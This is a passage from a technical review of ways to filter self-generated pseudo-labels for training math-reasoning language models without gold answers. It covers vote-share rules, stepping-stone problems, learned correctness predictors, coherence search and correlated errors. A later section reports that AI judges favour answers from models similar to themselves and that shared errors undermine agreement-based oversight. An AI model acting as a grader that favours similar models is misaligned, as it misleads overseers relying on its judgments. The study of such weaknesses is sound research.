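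Their remedy deals only with sampling error. It makes smaller updates on questions with a low vote share, where a fresh set of samples could easily produce a different winner. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 45.8% on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) when the update was tied to the vote share, against 42.0% for the same method with a fixed setting. On 500 MATH problems the gain was one point. On one very hard set of problems, where most pseudo-labels were wrong from the start, a small model trained this way became nearly unanimous in its wrong answers.

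### Votes on hard problems

In *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much problem difficulty matters. They sampled eight solutions from Qwen3-4B to each of 29,434 math problems and counted a vote as usable if at least half of the solutions agreed. They also looked separately at the problems on which at most six of the eight agreed. The last row below is calculated from the other two.

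| Problems | Number | No usable vote | Usable votes that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 29,434 | 9% | 87% |
| At most 6 of 8 agree | 9,218 | 28% | 69% |
| 7 or 8 of 8 agree | 20,216 | 0% | about 93% |

Filtering at an agreement threshold of one half gives a yield of 91% and a precision of 87%. Raising the threshold to seven votes out of eight lowers the yield to 69% and raises the precision to about 93%. On the 9,218 problems with low agreement, nearly a third of the usable votes are wrong, and only about half of these problems have a correct vote.

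Most of the 7% of errors in the last row probably occur where the model's favorite answer is wrong. If the favorite is correct, any wrong answer has a probability below one half, so its chance of getting seven or more votes out of eight is under 4%, and usually far lower. Mistakes in the answer key may account for some of the rest.

In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) took 64 samples per problem from two base models. The most common answer was much less accurate when few samples supported it, but when it was wrong, at least one of the 64 samples was often right. Voting therefore misses correct solutions that the models did produce for many hard problems.

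### Voting on easier problems instead

Chen and colleagues respond by moving the vote to other problems. For each problem with low agreement, the model writes three easier ones, such as a special case, a smaller version or a sub-problem. They call these "stepping stones". The model attempts each stone eight times, and a program keeps up to two stones that meet all of these conditions:

- At least six of the eight attempts agree.
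- The agreement is higher than on the original problem.
- The winning answer differs from the winning answer to the original problem.

The last condition excludes stones with the same answer as the original problem. Such a stone is usually the original problem reworded, so using it would mean relying on the same unreliable vote again.

Average agreement was 0.77 on the stones and 0.54 on the problems they were written for. The comparison overstates the difference, since Chen and colleagues had picked the original problems for low agreement. They also give a simplified mathematical argument, which assumes that a problem takes $k$ steps, that the model gets each step right with probability at most $\bar p$ but above one half, and that different step answers always lead to different final answers. Two attempts then agree only if they agree on every step, which happens with probability at most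 $\bar p^k$. For ten steps at 0.9, this bound is 35%. On a problem with a single step, attempts agree far more often, and a wrong answer rarely gets many votes. But because the argument assumes that the model is right more often than not on every step, it leaves out cases where the model's most common answer is wrong, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote.

They therefore had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, audit 27,563 stones. It classified 78% of the stones kept for training as sound, meaning well-posed and correctly answered, against 27% of those rejected for failing the conditions. Most of that difference comes from badly posed problems. Among the well-posed stones, 90% of those kept and 73% of those rejected had correct answers. The share of kept stones classified as sound was similar whether the vote on the original problem was right (78%), wrong (81%) or unusable (76%).

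A stone has its own answer, so it can't serve as a pseudo-label for the original problem. The model learns to match token probabilities from a frozen copy of itself, rather than being fine-tuned on selected solutions. The model in training first writes an attempt at the original problem without access to the stones. The frozen copy receives the problem, the stones, and the stones' worked solutions with the final answers removed, and assigns probabilities to each token of that attempt.

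Training with the stones raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on five math benchmarks from 41.0% to 54.2% in its faster mode, which omits the long private reasoning trace. When Chen and colleagues replaced the stones with the model's own majority-vote solution to the original problem, accuracy reached 45.2%, and with the gold solution it reached 44.9%. The larger Qwen3-8B reached 66.3% with the stones, 58.0% with the majority-vote solution and 53.3% with the gold solution.

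In training on the original problem, gold solutions did slightly worse than voted ones on the smaller model and clearly worse on the larger one, so wrong votes don't seem to be what held that training back. Stones seem to help for some other reason, perhaps because a worked example of a related problem is more useful for scoring an attempt than a finished solution that the attempt doesn't follow. The results are evidence for this way of training, but little evidence of how much a better filter would gain. The absolute scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Chen and colleagues report the best of several saved versions of the model for each benchmark, and identifying the best version requires gold answers.

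### Abstaining from weak votes

Another response is to give no label when the vote is weak. A vote-share threshold already does this, and SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), also requires a minimum lead over the runner-up. It accepts the winning answer only if its share is at least 0.375 and exceeds the runner-up's by more than 0.125. With 32 samples, that means at least 12 votes and a lead of at least five.

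They use the rule in reinforcement learning, where weak votes do more damage than in supervised fine-tuning. The algorithm rescales rewards within each group of samples. If a fraction $f$ of the samples gets a reward of 1 for matching the pseudo-label and the others get 0, the update for each matching sample is proportional to

$$\frac{1-f}{\sqrt{f(1-f)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

This is 3 when 10% of the samples match and 0.33 when 90% do, so the least reliable labels produce the largest update per sample unless something limits it.

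SCRL also labels some answers as wrong. It penalizes an answer if its share of the samples is below 0.125 and the solutions that lead to it have at least average entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The entropy test is meant to protect rare answers that might be right. These negative labels were almost always accurate on AMC problems, as expected when each question has one correct answer and many wrong ones.

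Yan and colleagues removed the parts one at a time, using Qwen2.5-3B:

| Version | AIME25 | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 8.4% | 41.5% |
| Accept every winning answer | 3.9% | 41.8% |
| No negative labels | 1.2% | 37.7% |
| No entropy test | 3.6% | 39.3% |

Abstaining gained 4.5 points on AIME25 and made no real difference on AMC. AIME25 is the harder competition, so this is what one would expect if abstaining matters most where votes are weak. But AIME25 has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem. The evidence for the negative labels is stronger, because removing them lowered scores on both tests. Supervised fine-tuning can't use them directly, though, since it can only teach a model to reproduce solutions.

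A method can also abstain too often. On Minerva, a set of physics-based math problems, the same small model reached 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with plain majority voting. Yan and colleagues think the model's answers were too dispersed to pass the tests, partly because it wrote the same result in several forms or with different rounding. If a program counts 0.33 and 1/3 as different answers, it splits the vote between them, which lowers the correct answer's share and makes any threshold harder to pass.

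SCRL's two tests mainly guard against scattered or close votes. In the roommates example, where the model answers 15 with probability 0.5 and 25 with probability 0.3, a large sample would comfortably pass both tests, and SCRL would label 15 as correct.

### Weighting by vote share

Yu and colleagues avoid choosing a single answer. Their method, RESTRAIN, treats every answer among the samples as the pseudo-label in turn, computes the training loss for each, and adds the losses up with weights

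$$w_j = \frac{g(f_j)}{\sum_l g(f_l)},$$

where $f_j$ is the vote share of answer $j$ and $g$ is a function that increases with it. If $g$ were simply the vote share, the answer 25 would have a weight of about 0.3 in the roommates example, whereas majority voting would give it none. The wrong answer would still have the larger weight. A steeper $g$ brings the method closer to majority voting.

If even the most common answer to a question has fewer votes than a set minimum, RESTRAIN gives no reward to any sample and penalizes all of them. It also scales each question's update by a weight based on the vote share of the most common answer. Yu and colleagues compute this weight once, from the model before training, so that growing agreement during training can't inflate it. They report that fixed weights worked better than weights recomputed during training.

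The RESTRAIN paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 math problems and tested it on four math and two science benchmarks. RESTRAIN averaged 51.0%, plain majority voting 42.2%, and training with gold answers 51.4%. RESTRAIN came close to gold-answer training largely because it did better on the science benchmarks. On the four math benchmarks, RESTRAIN averaged 46.1%, majority voting 40.0%, and gold answers 49.0%, so RESTRAIN closed about two thirds of the gap between majority voting and gold answers.

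One of the methods compared with RESTRAIN trains only on questions with a high vote share, similar to the rule of Shi and colleagues. It averaged 40.4% on the math benchmarks, hardly better than majority voting on every question. RESTRAIN changes several things at once, so its lead over this filter can't be credited to the weights alone. A user could try the weights separately in supervised fine-tuning by multiplying each solution's loss by a weight based on its answer's vote share.

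## Confidence scores and learned predictors of correctness

A confidence score requires only one solution and the model that wrote it, whereas an agreement filter requires a second model and a vote requires repeated samples. A program scores every solution in the pool, sorts them, and keeps those with the highest scores.

### Three ways to score a single solution

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway as it writes. For a solution of $n$ tokens, the *length-normalized log-probability* is

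$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{question, earlier tokens}).$$

The average log-probability of a solution's $n$ tokens is always negative or zero, and values closer to zero mean more confidence. Without the division by $n$, long solutions would score lower merely for being long. For example, four tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of 0.41, while ten tokens at 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.35, even though every token in the longer text is more probable. Averaging gives the longer text the higher score, $-0.11$ compared with $-0.22$.

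Averaging has a cost, which is that a single doubtful step hardly affects the score. Suppose the weak model's wrong solution to the roommates question is 50 tokens long. The token at which it skips the doubling had a probability of only 0.3, and every other token had 0.98. The score is

$$\frac{\log 0.3 + 49 \log 0.98}{50} \approx -0.044.$$

A correct solution in slightly unusual wording, with a probability of 0.95 for every token, has a mean log-probability of $-0.051$ and ranks below any solution whose tokens are more probable on average. On long reasoning chains, this score largely measures how predictable the wording is.

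*Stated confidence* is the number, such as "90%", that a model generates when prompted for the probability that its answer is right. The model generates this number as ordinary text, so it may not match the probabilities the model assigned to the solution. If the model outputs "95%" for most answers, the score can't rank those answers.

A *learned predictor* is a small, separate network that uses the language model's hidden states to estimate whether a solution is correct. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes at each token, and the model uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. The predictor takes a hidden state as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Unlike the other two scores, it requires training on solutions that someone has already marked right or wrong.

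### Why selection needs ranking more than calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it can be read as a probability, so that 80% of the solutions with a score of 0.8 are right. It *ranks* well if right solutions tend to score higher than wrong ones. A score can have one property without the other. If a weak model is right 40% of the time, giving every solution a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. Scoring every right solution 0.99 and every wrong one 0.90 allows perfect selection, even though the scores are badly calibrated.

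A rule that keeps the 500 highest-scoring solutions depends only on how the scores rank the solutions. Squaring all the scores would ruin their calibration, but the rule would keep the same 500. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, which Gorbett and Jana call AUROC. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

A predictor can get better at ranking solutions while its calibration gets worse. In *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), increasing the training data for a learned predictor on chess puzzles from 10,000 to 50,000 examples raised its AUC from 0.89 to 0.96, but also raised its average calibration error from 0.01 to 0.02. For selection, the predictor trained on 50,000 examples is clearly better.

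Calibration becomes useful when someone has to decide how many solutions to keep. With calibrated scores, the average score of the kept solutions estimates their precision. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a way to choose a cutoff that doesn't rely on calibration, but it needs some gold answers from the target problems. If $n$ of the labeled solutions pass a threshold and a fraction $\hat r$ of them are wrong, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true error rate above that threshold is at most

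$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 500 solutions above the threshold, 5% of them wrong, and $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound on the error rate is 9.8%. This guarantee holds only for a single threshold fixed in advance. In the chess test, the threshold was chosen after comparing thousands, and with a correction for those comparisons, no threshold had a bound that met the 10% target. The error rate on held-out puzzles did stay below the target.

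### Trust Functions

The learned predictor in *Trust Functions* works in four steps on math problems:

1. The weak model solves problems from the MATH training set, and a program marks each solution right or wrong by comparing its answer with the gold answer.
2. The predictor, a network of eight layers, learns to output a high number for right solutions and a low number for wrong ones. Its only input is the weak model's last-layer hidden state at the final token of the solution.
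3. The weak model writes one solution to each problem in Omni-MATH, a harder set of competition problems, and the predictor scores them. Nobody uses gold answers to rank these solutions.
4. The highest-scoring solutions supply the pseudo-labels for training the strong model.

The final token's hidden state is a sensible input for the predictor because the model computes it from the whole question and solution. On chess puzzles, using it gave an AUC of 0.96. Averaging the hidden states over all output tokens gave 0.77, and using the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer, gave 0.74. The last figure is well above the 0.5 of random guessing, so a good part of the ranking can come from recognizing easy questions. On chess, training the predictor on only 1,000 marked examples still gave an AUC of 0.84.

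For math, Uzunoğlu and colleagues train the strong model with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. As in SCRL, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward for those that match the pseudo-label. The weak model's reasoning chains aren't used after selection. A wrong pseudo-label may also do less damage than in supervised fine-tuning, because if none of the strong model's solutions reaches that wrong answer, they all get zero reward and the question has no effect on training.

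#### The same ranking quality, different precision

With Qwen3-1.7B as the weak model, the predictor had an AUC of 0.83 on Omni-MATH, and 69% of the selected answers were correct. In a separate experiment on MATH, with Gemma3-1B as the weak model and a predictor trained on GSM8K, the AUC was 0.84 and the precision 95%. (One appendix table gives different datasets for this second predictor, which conflicts with the description of the experiment.)

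The precision differs so much because the weak models differ in accuracy and the filter kept different shares of their solutions. Gemma3-1B solves about 44% of MATH test problems, and the filter kept 500 of about 7,500 solutions, or 7%, so it could take only the highest-ranked solutions from a set with many correct ones. On Omni-MATH, the filter kept 416 of 2,749 solutions, or 15%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues set the number to keep by multiplying the count of correct solutions by the predictor's precision on its training data. If that precision was between 69% and 100%, the weak model solved between 15% and 22% of the problems, so the filter had to find most of the correct solutions to reach high precision.

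In a simple model, this is enough to explain the gap. The model assumes that the scores of right and wrong solutions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the measured AUC. At the accuracy and yield of the MATH experiment, the predicted precision is 94%. For Omni-MATH, it is between 50% and 65%, depending on the weak model's accuracy. AUC is therefore a poor guide to precision unless the weak model's accuracy and the share of solutions the filter keeps are also known.

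#### What the selected answers achieved

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested the trained models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). All the models are from the Qwen3 family. Within each column, every method trained on the same number of questions. Each heading lists the weak model first, then the strong model.

| Training answers | 1.7B → 4B | 1.7B → 8B | 4B → 8B | 8B → 8B |
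| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained) | 10.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Unfiltered | 19.6% | 26.0% | 27.2% | 26.8% |
| Highest log-probability | 20.7% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| Highest stated confidence | 18.7% | 25.9% | 27.1% | 26.5% |
| Highest learned score | 22.0% | 26.6% | 27.9% | 27.4% |
| Gold | 22.9% | 27.4% | 28.7% | 28.4% |

The unfiltered answers give most of the gain. In the first column, they raise accuracy by 8.7 points, compared with 12.0 for gold answers. The learned predictor adds another 2.4 points in that column and 0.6 or 0.7 in the others. Log-probability gives higher accuracy than the unfiltered answers in two columns and lower accuracy in the other two, while stated confidence gives lower accuracy in all four.

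The paper's subtitle calls the results "near-lossless", which the paper defines as no statistically significant difference from training on gold answers. Two of the four columns meet this definition. In the first column, gold answers were significantly better ($p = 0.012$), although the predictor recovered 92.5% of the gain over the untrained strong model, compared with 72.5% for unfiltered answers. These percentages differ from the PGR of Burns and colleagues, which uses the weak model as its baseline.

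The unfiltered baseline may be stronger than one a user could build without an answer key. Uzunoğlu and colleagues built it by grouping the questions by difficulty and using the weak model's true accuracy in each group to decide how many questions to draw from it. If that favored groups where the weak model did well, the unfiltered answers were correct more often than a plain random sample would have been.

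The baseline may also be strong because Qwen models' math scores can rise in reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. Earlier work had found Llama models much less prone to this, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues repeated the test on 500 MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the strong model. The untrained model scored 45.8%. Its score fell to 43.0% after training with unfiltered answers, 41.3% with log-probability and 44.2% with stated confidence, but rose to 51.1% with the learned predictor and 51.7% with gold answers. This is the paper's best evidence that the predictor offers a benefit that log-probability and stated confidence don't, although it covers only one pair of models, and even gold answers raised the score by only 5.9 percentage points.

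Ranking the solutions with a 72-billion-parameter reward model made for math, which would count as outside help, gave 23.3% in the first column and 27.5% in the third. The small predictor is therefore about as useful as a much larger scorer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried an agreement filter with two weak models on multiple-choice questions, where it did worse than the predictor on average in every setting. They didn't try it on math, where wrong answers coincide less often, so their results don't show which method is better there.

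### Whether borrowed labels respect the no-answer-key condition

The predictor ranks the Omni-MATH solutions without gold answers, but it learned to rank from gold answers to MATH problems. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend this by arguing that labels are plentiful for well-studied benchmarks and scarce for the problems people care about, so it makes sense to learn from the benchmarks and apply the result to those problems. They add that the method still works when the weak model solves fewer than 5% of AIME problems. This shows that the weak model can be very weak, but it doesn't address whether using the labels is legitimate.

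MATH and Omni-MATH both consist of competition problems with a checkable final answer. If they count as the same kind of question, the predictor is ruled out for the same reason as the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues. If they count as different kinds, a user would need gold answers to some of the new problems to check that the predictor still works on them.

A predictor trained on one kind of question can fail badly on another. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a predictor on chess puzzles and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUC was 0.56, barely better than guessing. A predictor trained on one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, did much better on five others, with an average AUC of 0.92. But three of the five had AUCs above 0.99, which is implausibly high for questions the predictor had never seen, so those benchmarks may share questions with the MMLU training data. On the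 other two, SciQ and SocialIQA, the AUC was 0.85 and 0.76. The math results lie in the same range. Nobody has tested whether a predictor trained on problems with short answers works on problems without them, which is the kind of transfer that would matter most for future use.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labeled problems to judge hard ones. Every method did worse when the data had a conspicuous feature unrelated to truth, and some did worse when there were unequal numbers of right and wrong examples. Without labels, such failures could go unnoticed.

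The objection is weaker against using labels in general. Yang and colleagues' filter uses no labels, but they fine-tune their weak model on about as many gold solutions as the MATH training set contains. *Trust Functions* takes an off-the-shelf weak model and uses the labels for the filter. Someone who has answers to easy problems but not to hard ones can reasonably do either. But a learned predictor isn't an option for someone with no answers, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues acknowledge.

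### Filters that need few labels

*Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu et al., 2026) reduces the number of gold answers needed to train the filter to 200. A very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, both writes and judges the solutions. One copy solves 200 labeled word problems from Orca-Math, and a program marks the solutions. Another copy then learns to output "true" or "false" after reading a problem and its solution. Kato and colleagues expect this to work because judging a solution is usually easier than writing one.

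The trained judge went through solutions to 100,000 unlabeled problems and accepted 34,731. From these, Kato and colleagues kept the 2,911 about which the judge was most certain, and fine-tuned the original model on them together with the 200 labeled problems:

| Training set | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 labeled problems | 26.6% |
| 200 labeled, all 100,000 solutions | 25.6% |
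| 200 labeled, 34,731 accepted by the judge | 27.4% |
| 200 labeled, 2,911 most certain | 30.1% |
| 3,000 labeled problems | 30.6% |

Unlike in the Qwen3 results above, unfiltered data was nearly worthless here. The model was trained by supervised fine-tuning on its own solutions, most of which were probably wrong. The best filter reached 30.1%, compared with 30.6% for 3,000 labels, a difference of only two or three problems on a test of 500. Kato and colleagues used another 500 labeled problems to decide when to stop training and how strict to make the filter. If those are counted on both sides, the filter needed 700 labels rather than 3,500, which reduces the saving from a factor of 15 to a factor of 5.

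They measured the judge's certainty by entropy, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token:

$$h = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v),$$

where $v$ runs over every token the judge could output. Kato and colleagues found that precision rose sharply among the 10% of solutions with the lowest entropy but hardly changed when they ranked solutions by token probability. They attribute the difference to poor calibration of the probabilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because precision at a given yield depends only on the ranking. If "true" and "false" were the only possible outputs, entropy would fall steadily as the probability of "true" rose above one half, and both scores would give the same ranking. The difference may come from the other tokens. When "true" has a probability of 0.6, entropy is 0.67 if "false" has the rest and about 2.5 if a hundred unrelated tokens share it.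 Low entropy therefore also excludes cases in which the judge was close to giving neither verdict.

He, Liu and Sanchez (2026), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision*, apply entropy to answers instead of tokens. Their method, Semi-CoT, samples several solutions to each question and computes

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

where $K$ is the number of samples and $p_c$ is the vote share of answer $c$. Unanimous samples give 0 and samples that all differ give 1. With three samples, the only other possible value is 0.58, for a two-to-one split, so this is essentially the vote-share rule with a different scale. Although the method is called semi-supervised, the filter uses no labels.

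On GSM8K, the filter kept 81 of 90 questions, and 74 of the 81 answers were right, a precision of 91.4%. But the model, which He and colleagues don't name, solved 89 of 100 GSM8K questions without filtering, so the filter can't have added much. It seems to have helped more on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, where 34 of the 35 kept answers were right and the model's usual accuracy was 88%. He and colleagues put the selected solutions into the prompt as worked examples, without fine-tuning any model. This changed accuracy by between $-2$ and $+2$ points, which is one or two answers on samples of 50 and 100 questions.

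### Searching for labels that fit together

Scoring solutions one at a time ignores how the judgments relate to each other. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for a complete set of true/false labels that makes sense as a whole to a pretrained model, one that has had no further training to follow instructions. They use no gold labels in the search. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a set of labels the score

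$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) - I.$$

Here $x_i$ is a question with a proposed solution, $y_i$ is its label, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The sum measures how well the model can predict each label after reading the others in its prompt. If the model gives each of 100 labels a probability of 0.9, the sum is about $-11$; if it gives each a probability of 0.6, the sum is about $-51$. Labels that follow a pattern the model recognizes, such as mathematical correctness, should score well. Labeling everything "true" would also score well, so $I$ counts contradictions, such as two solutions to the same question that have different final answers but are both labeled "true".

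Trying every combination of labels is impossible, so the search proceeds step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if $U$ has risen. If it has fallen, keep the change only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

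Correct labels can then replace earlier wrong ones. Wen and colleagues used Llama 3 8B to test the method on judging whether solutions to GSM8K problems were right. A model fine-tuned on the labels from the search was as accurate as one fine-tuned on gold labels.

This result is striking because the labels came from the model's own judgment of what fits together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains such methods as favoring labels that a pretrained model can easily predict, and proves that they work when the model closely approximates how the data arose. ICM fails when the model's prior knowledge doesn't suggest the right pattern. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing.

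The search also contributed less to the GSM8K result than it first appears. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried simpler methods on the same tasks. One method for GSM8K has the model score each solution. If the highest-scoring solution to a question scores high enough, the method labels it and any others with the same final answer as true. It labels the rest as false. Fine-tuning on these labels almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels. However, accuracy with gold labels was not very high. When Shrivastava and colleagues put gold-labeled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, the model judged about 68% of solutions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

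Fine-tuning on gold labels pulled ahead of the label-free methods when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples. It improved by around 10 percentage points, while the label-free methods improved less, stayed level or collapsed. They didn't test ICM at this size because it was too slow. Each new label requires the model to process all the existing ones again, so the computation grows with the square of the number of labels. They also had trouble reproducing ICM on two other tasks. On one, judging which of two chatbot replies is better, the labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished.

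One could use these methods to filter the weak model's solutions by keeping those labeled "true". Neither group reports the precision of such a filter, and the labels' overall accuracy doesn't determine it. Shrivastava and colleagues note that their training sets had roughly equal numbers of right and wrong examples. But only 11% of Gemma-2b's solutions to MATH problems are correct, so if a judge correctly labeled 68% of the right solutions and 68% of the wrong ones, about 80% of the solutions it labeled "true" would be wrong.

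## Mistakes that agreement cannot detect

Two models can both answer 15 to the roommates question by coincidence. One ignores the word "twice" and adds 5 to 10. The other doubles 10 to get 20, then misreads "five more" as "five fewer" and subtracts 5. If both models ignore "twice", they make a shared error, because they reach the same wrong answer for the same reason.

An agreement filter accepts matching wrong answers whether they match by chance or because both models made the same error, but only the shared error is likely to recur on a second attempt. Suppose each model's wrong answers are spread evenly over 17 values, which gives a coincidence rate $c$ of about 0.06. After a chance match, the probability that both models give that value again on a fresh attempt is at most $(1/17)^2$, or about 0.3%. If both models overlook the word "twice" in a problem nine times out of ten, the probability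 is 81%. Extra samples can therefore remove chance matches from the selected set, but they leave most of the shared errors.

Shared errors have several likely sources. Models from different developers learn from much of the same internet text, including its mistakes. Some questions contain an important word that is easy to overlook, so any solver may misread them in the same way. In Yang and colleagues' filter, the strong model also reads four unchecked example solutions from the weak model before it answers, and if one of them skips a step, the strong model may skip steps too. Drawing new examples for every question would at least stop a single faulty solution from influencing the whole pool.

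### The effect on precision

With Gemma-2b as the weak model on GSM8K, both models are right on about 14% of questions and both wrong on about 33%, and the value of $c$ that fits the measured precision is 0.06. Suppose $c$ were 0.30 and both accuracies stayed the same. The precision formula then gives

$$\frac{0.14}{0.14 + 0.33 \times 0.30} \approx 0.59.$$

In a pool of 7,000 questions, the change looks like this:

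| | $c = 0.06$ | $c = 0.30$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers kept | 980 | 980 |
| Wrong answers kept | 139 | 693 |
| Yield | 16% | 24% |
| Precision | 88% | 59% |

The filter keeps five times as many wrong answers and the same number of correct ones. A user without an answer key would see only that it keeps more answers, which looks like an improvement.

Shared errors don't need to be very common to have this effect. If they affect a fraction $h$ of the questions that both models miss, and wrong answers to the other questions still coincide 6% of the time, then

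$$c = h + 0.06\,(1-h),$$

and $c$ reaches 0.30 when $h$ is about a quarter.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, which is $c$ for multiple-choice questions. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the average over all pairs of 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice.

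People who write multiple-choice tests pick wrong options that look plausible. Two models can therefore choose the same wrong option more often than they would at random, even if they didn't learn the mistake from the same text. Either way, their answers match, and a filter based on agreement would accept them.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' regressions, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong by 2 to 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by 8 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them. Filtering answers by whether those two models agree would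 hardly be better than comparing one model with itself.

When two models both miss a question, more accurate models also tend to agree more often on the wrong answer. If two Helm models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts that they agree on about 74% of the questions they both miss, instead of 60%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rise is only about 5 points. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this trend, because two models that both answer such a question correctly are counted as sharing a mistake. Suppose 3% of the key is wrong, and the models give the same answer on half of the questions they really both miss. If they really both miss 30% of the questions, the measured rate is 18/33, or 55%. If they really both miss only 6%, it is 6/9, or 67%, although the real rate is still half.

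Even if the trend is real, better models don't make a filter worse on the same questions. Two models that are each right half the time, with $c = 0.60$, give a precision of 63%. If both improve to 70% and $c$ rises to 0.74, precision rises to 88%, because the models make far fewer mistakes. The higher $c$ lowers precision when people use the better models on harder problems. If accuracy on those problems is back to 50% and $c$ is still 0.74, precision is 57% rather than 63%.

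Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

For models with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on questions with $k$ options, the expected agreement is

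$$p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}.$$

This is the yield of an agreement filter when $c = 1/(k-1)$. Two models that are right on 60% and 70% of four-option questions should agree 46% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, $\kappa$ is $0.14/0.54 = 0.26$. The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities models assign to the options instead of single answers.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models had higher $\kappa$. This is less direct evidence about filters than Kim and colleagues' rate, because $\kappa$ also rises when two models answer the same questions correctly, and that overlap can help a filter.

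Both studies use multiple-choice questions, and wrong answers can vary more in open-ended math. The values of $c$ fitted to Yang and colleagues' GSM8K results were between 0.06 and 0.19. Mistral-7b, the most accurate of the three weak models, had the highest value. This agrees with the trend, but three models are too few to establish one. On 4% of the OlympiadBench problems, Liu's four large models all gave the same wrong answer, so shared errors occur in open-ended math, even among strong models from different developers.

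Asking one model to judge another's solutions, instead of comparing final answers, doesn't avoid the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). Even after adjusting for accuracy, they found that all nine judges favored models similar to themselves.

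Differences between the two models also seem to help in training. In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments on 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, the strong model gained more on tasks where it differed more from its weak teacher. The correlation between similarity and gain was $-0.85$, but only $-0.35$ after adjusting for the accuracy gap between the models. Goel and colleagues think part of the gain comes from knowledge that the weak model has and the strong one lacks. An agreement filter can't pass on that knowledge, because it drops every question on which the two models' answers differ.

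### The second round of selection

In Yang and colleagues' GSM8K experiments, the two models are least independent in the second round, when both are copies of the same strong model. Yang and colleagues think a match is still informative because the copies learned from different reasoning chains. But the filter compares only final answers, and both copies have learned the same answer to every question selected in the first round.

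On those questions, a match may only show that the training worked. With Gemma-2b as the weak model, about 12% of the first-round pseudo-labels are wrong. Let $r$ be the probability that a copy repeats a wrong answer it has learned, and suppose it repeats a correct one 95% of the time. If the copies are otherwise independent, and matches on some new answer are rare, precision on these questions after the second round is

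$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.95^2}{0.88 \times 0.95^2 + 0.12\, r^2}.$$

This is 96% at $r = 0.5$, up from 88%, but only 89% at $r = 0.9$, where the second round tests almost nothing. Supervised fine-tuning raises $r$ because it makes the solutions in the training set more likely. A user can roughly estimate $r$ without gold answers by measuring the share of first-round labels that both copies repeat. If the share is close to 100%, the copies are reproducing their training solutions from memory.

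A match tells more about the questions that the first round dropped, because neither copy has learned an answer to them. The strong model was right on about half of these in the first round:

$$\frac{0.56 - 0.14}{1 - 0.16} = 0.50.$$

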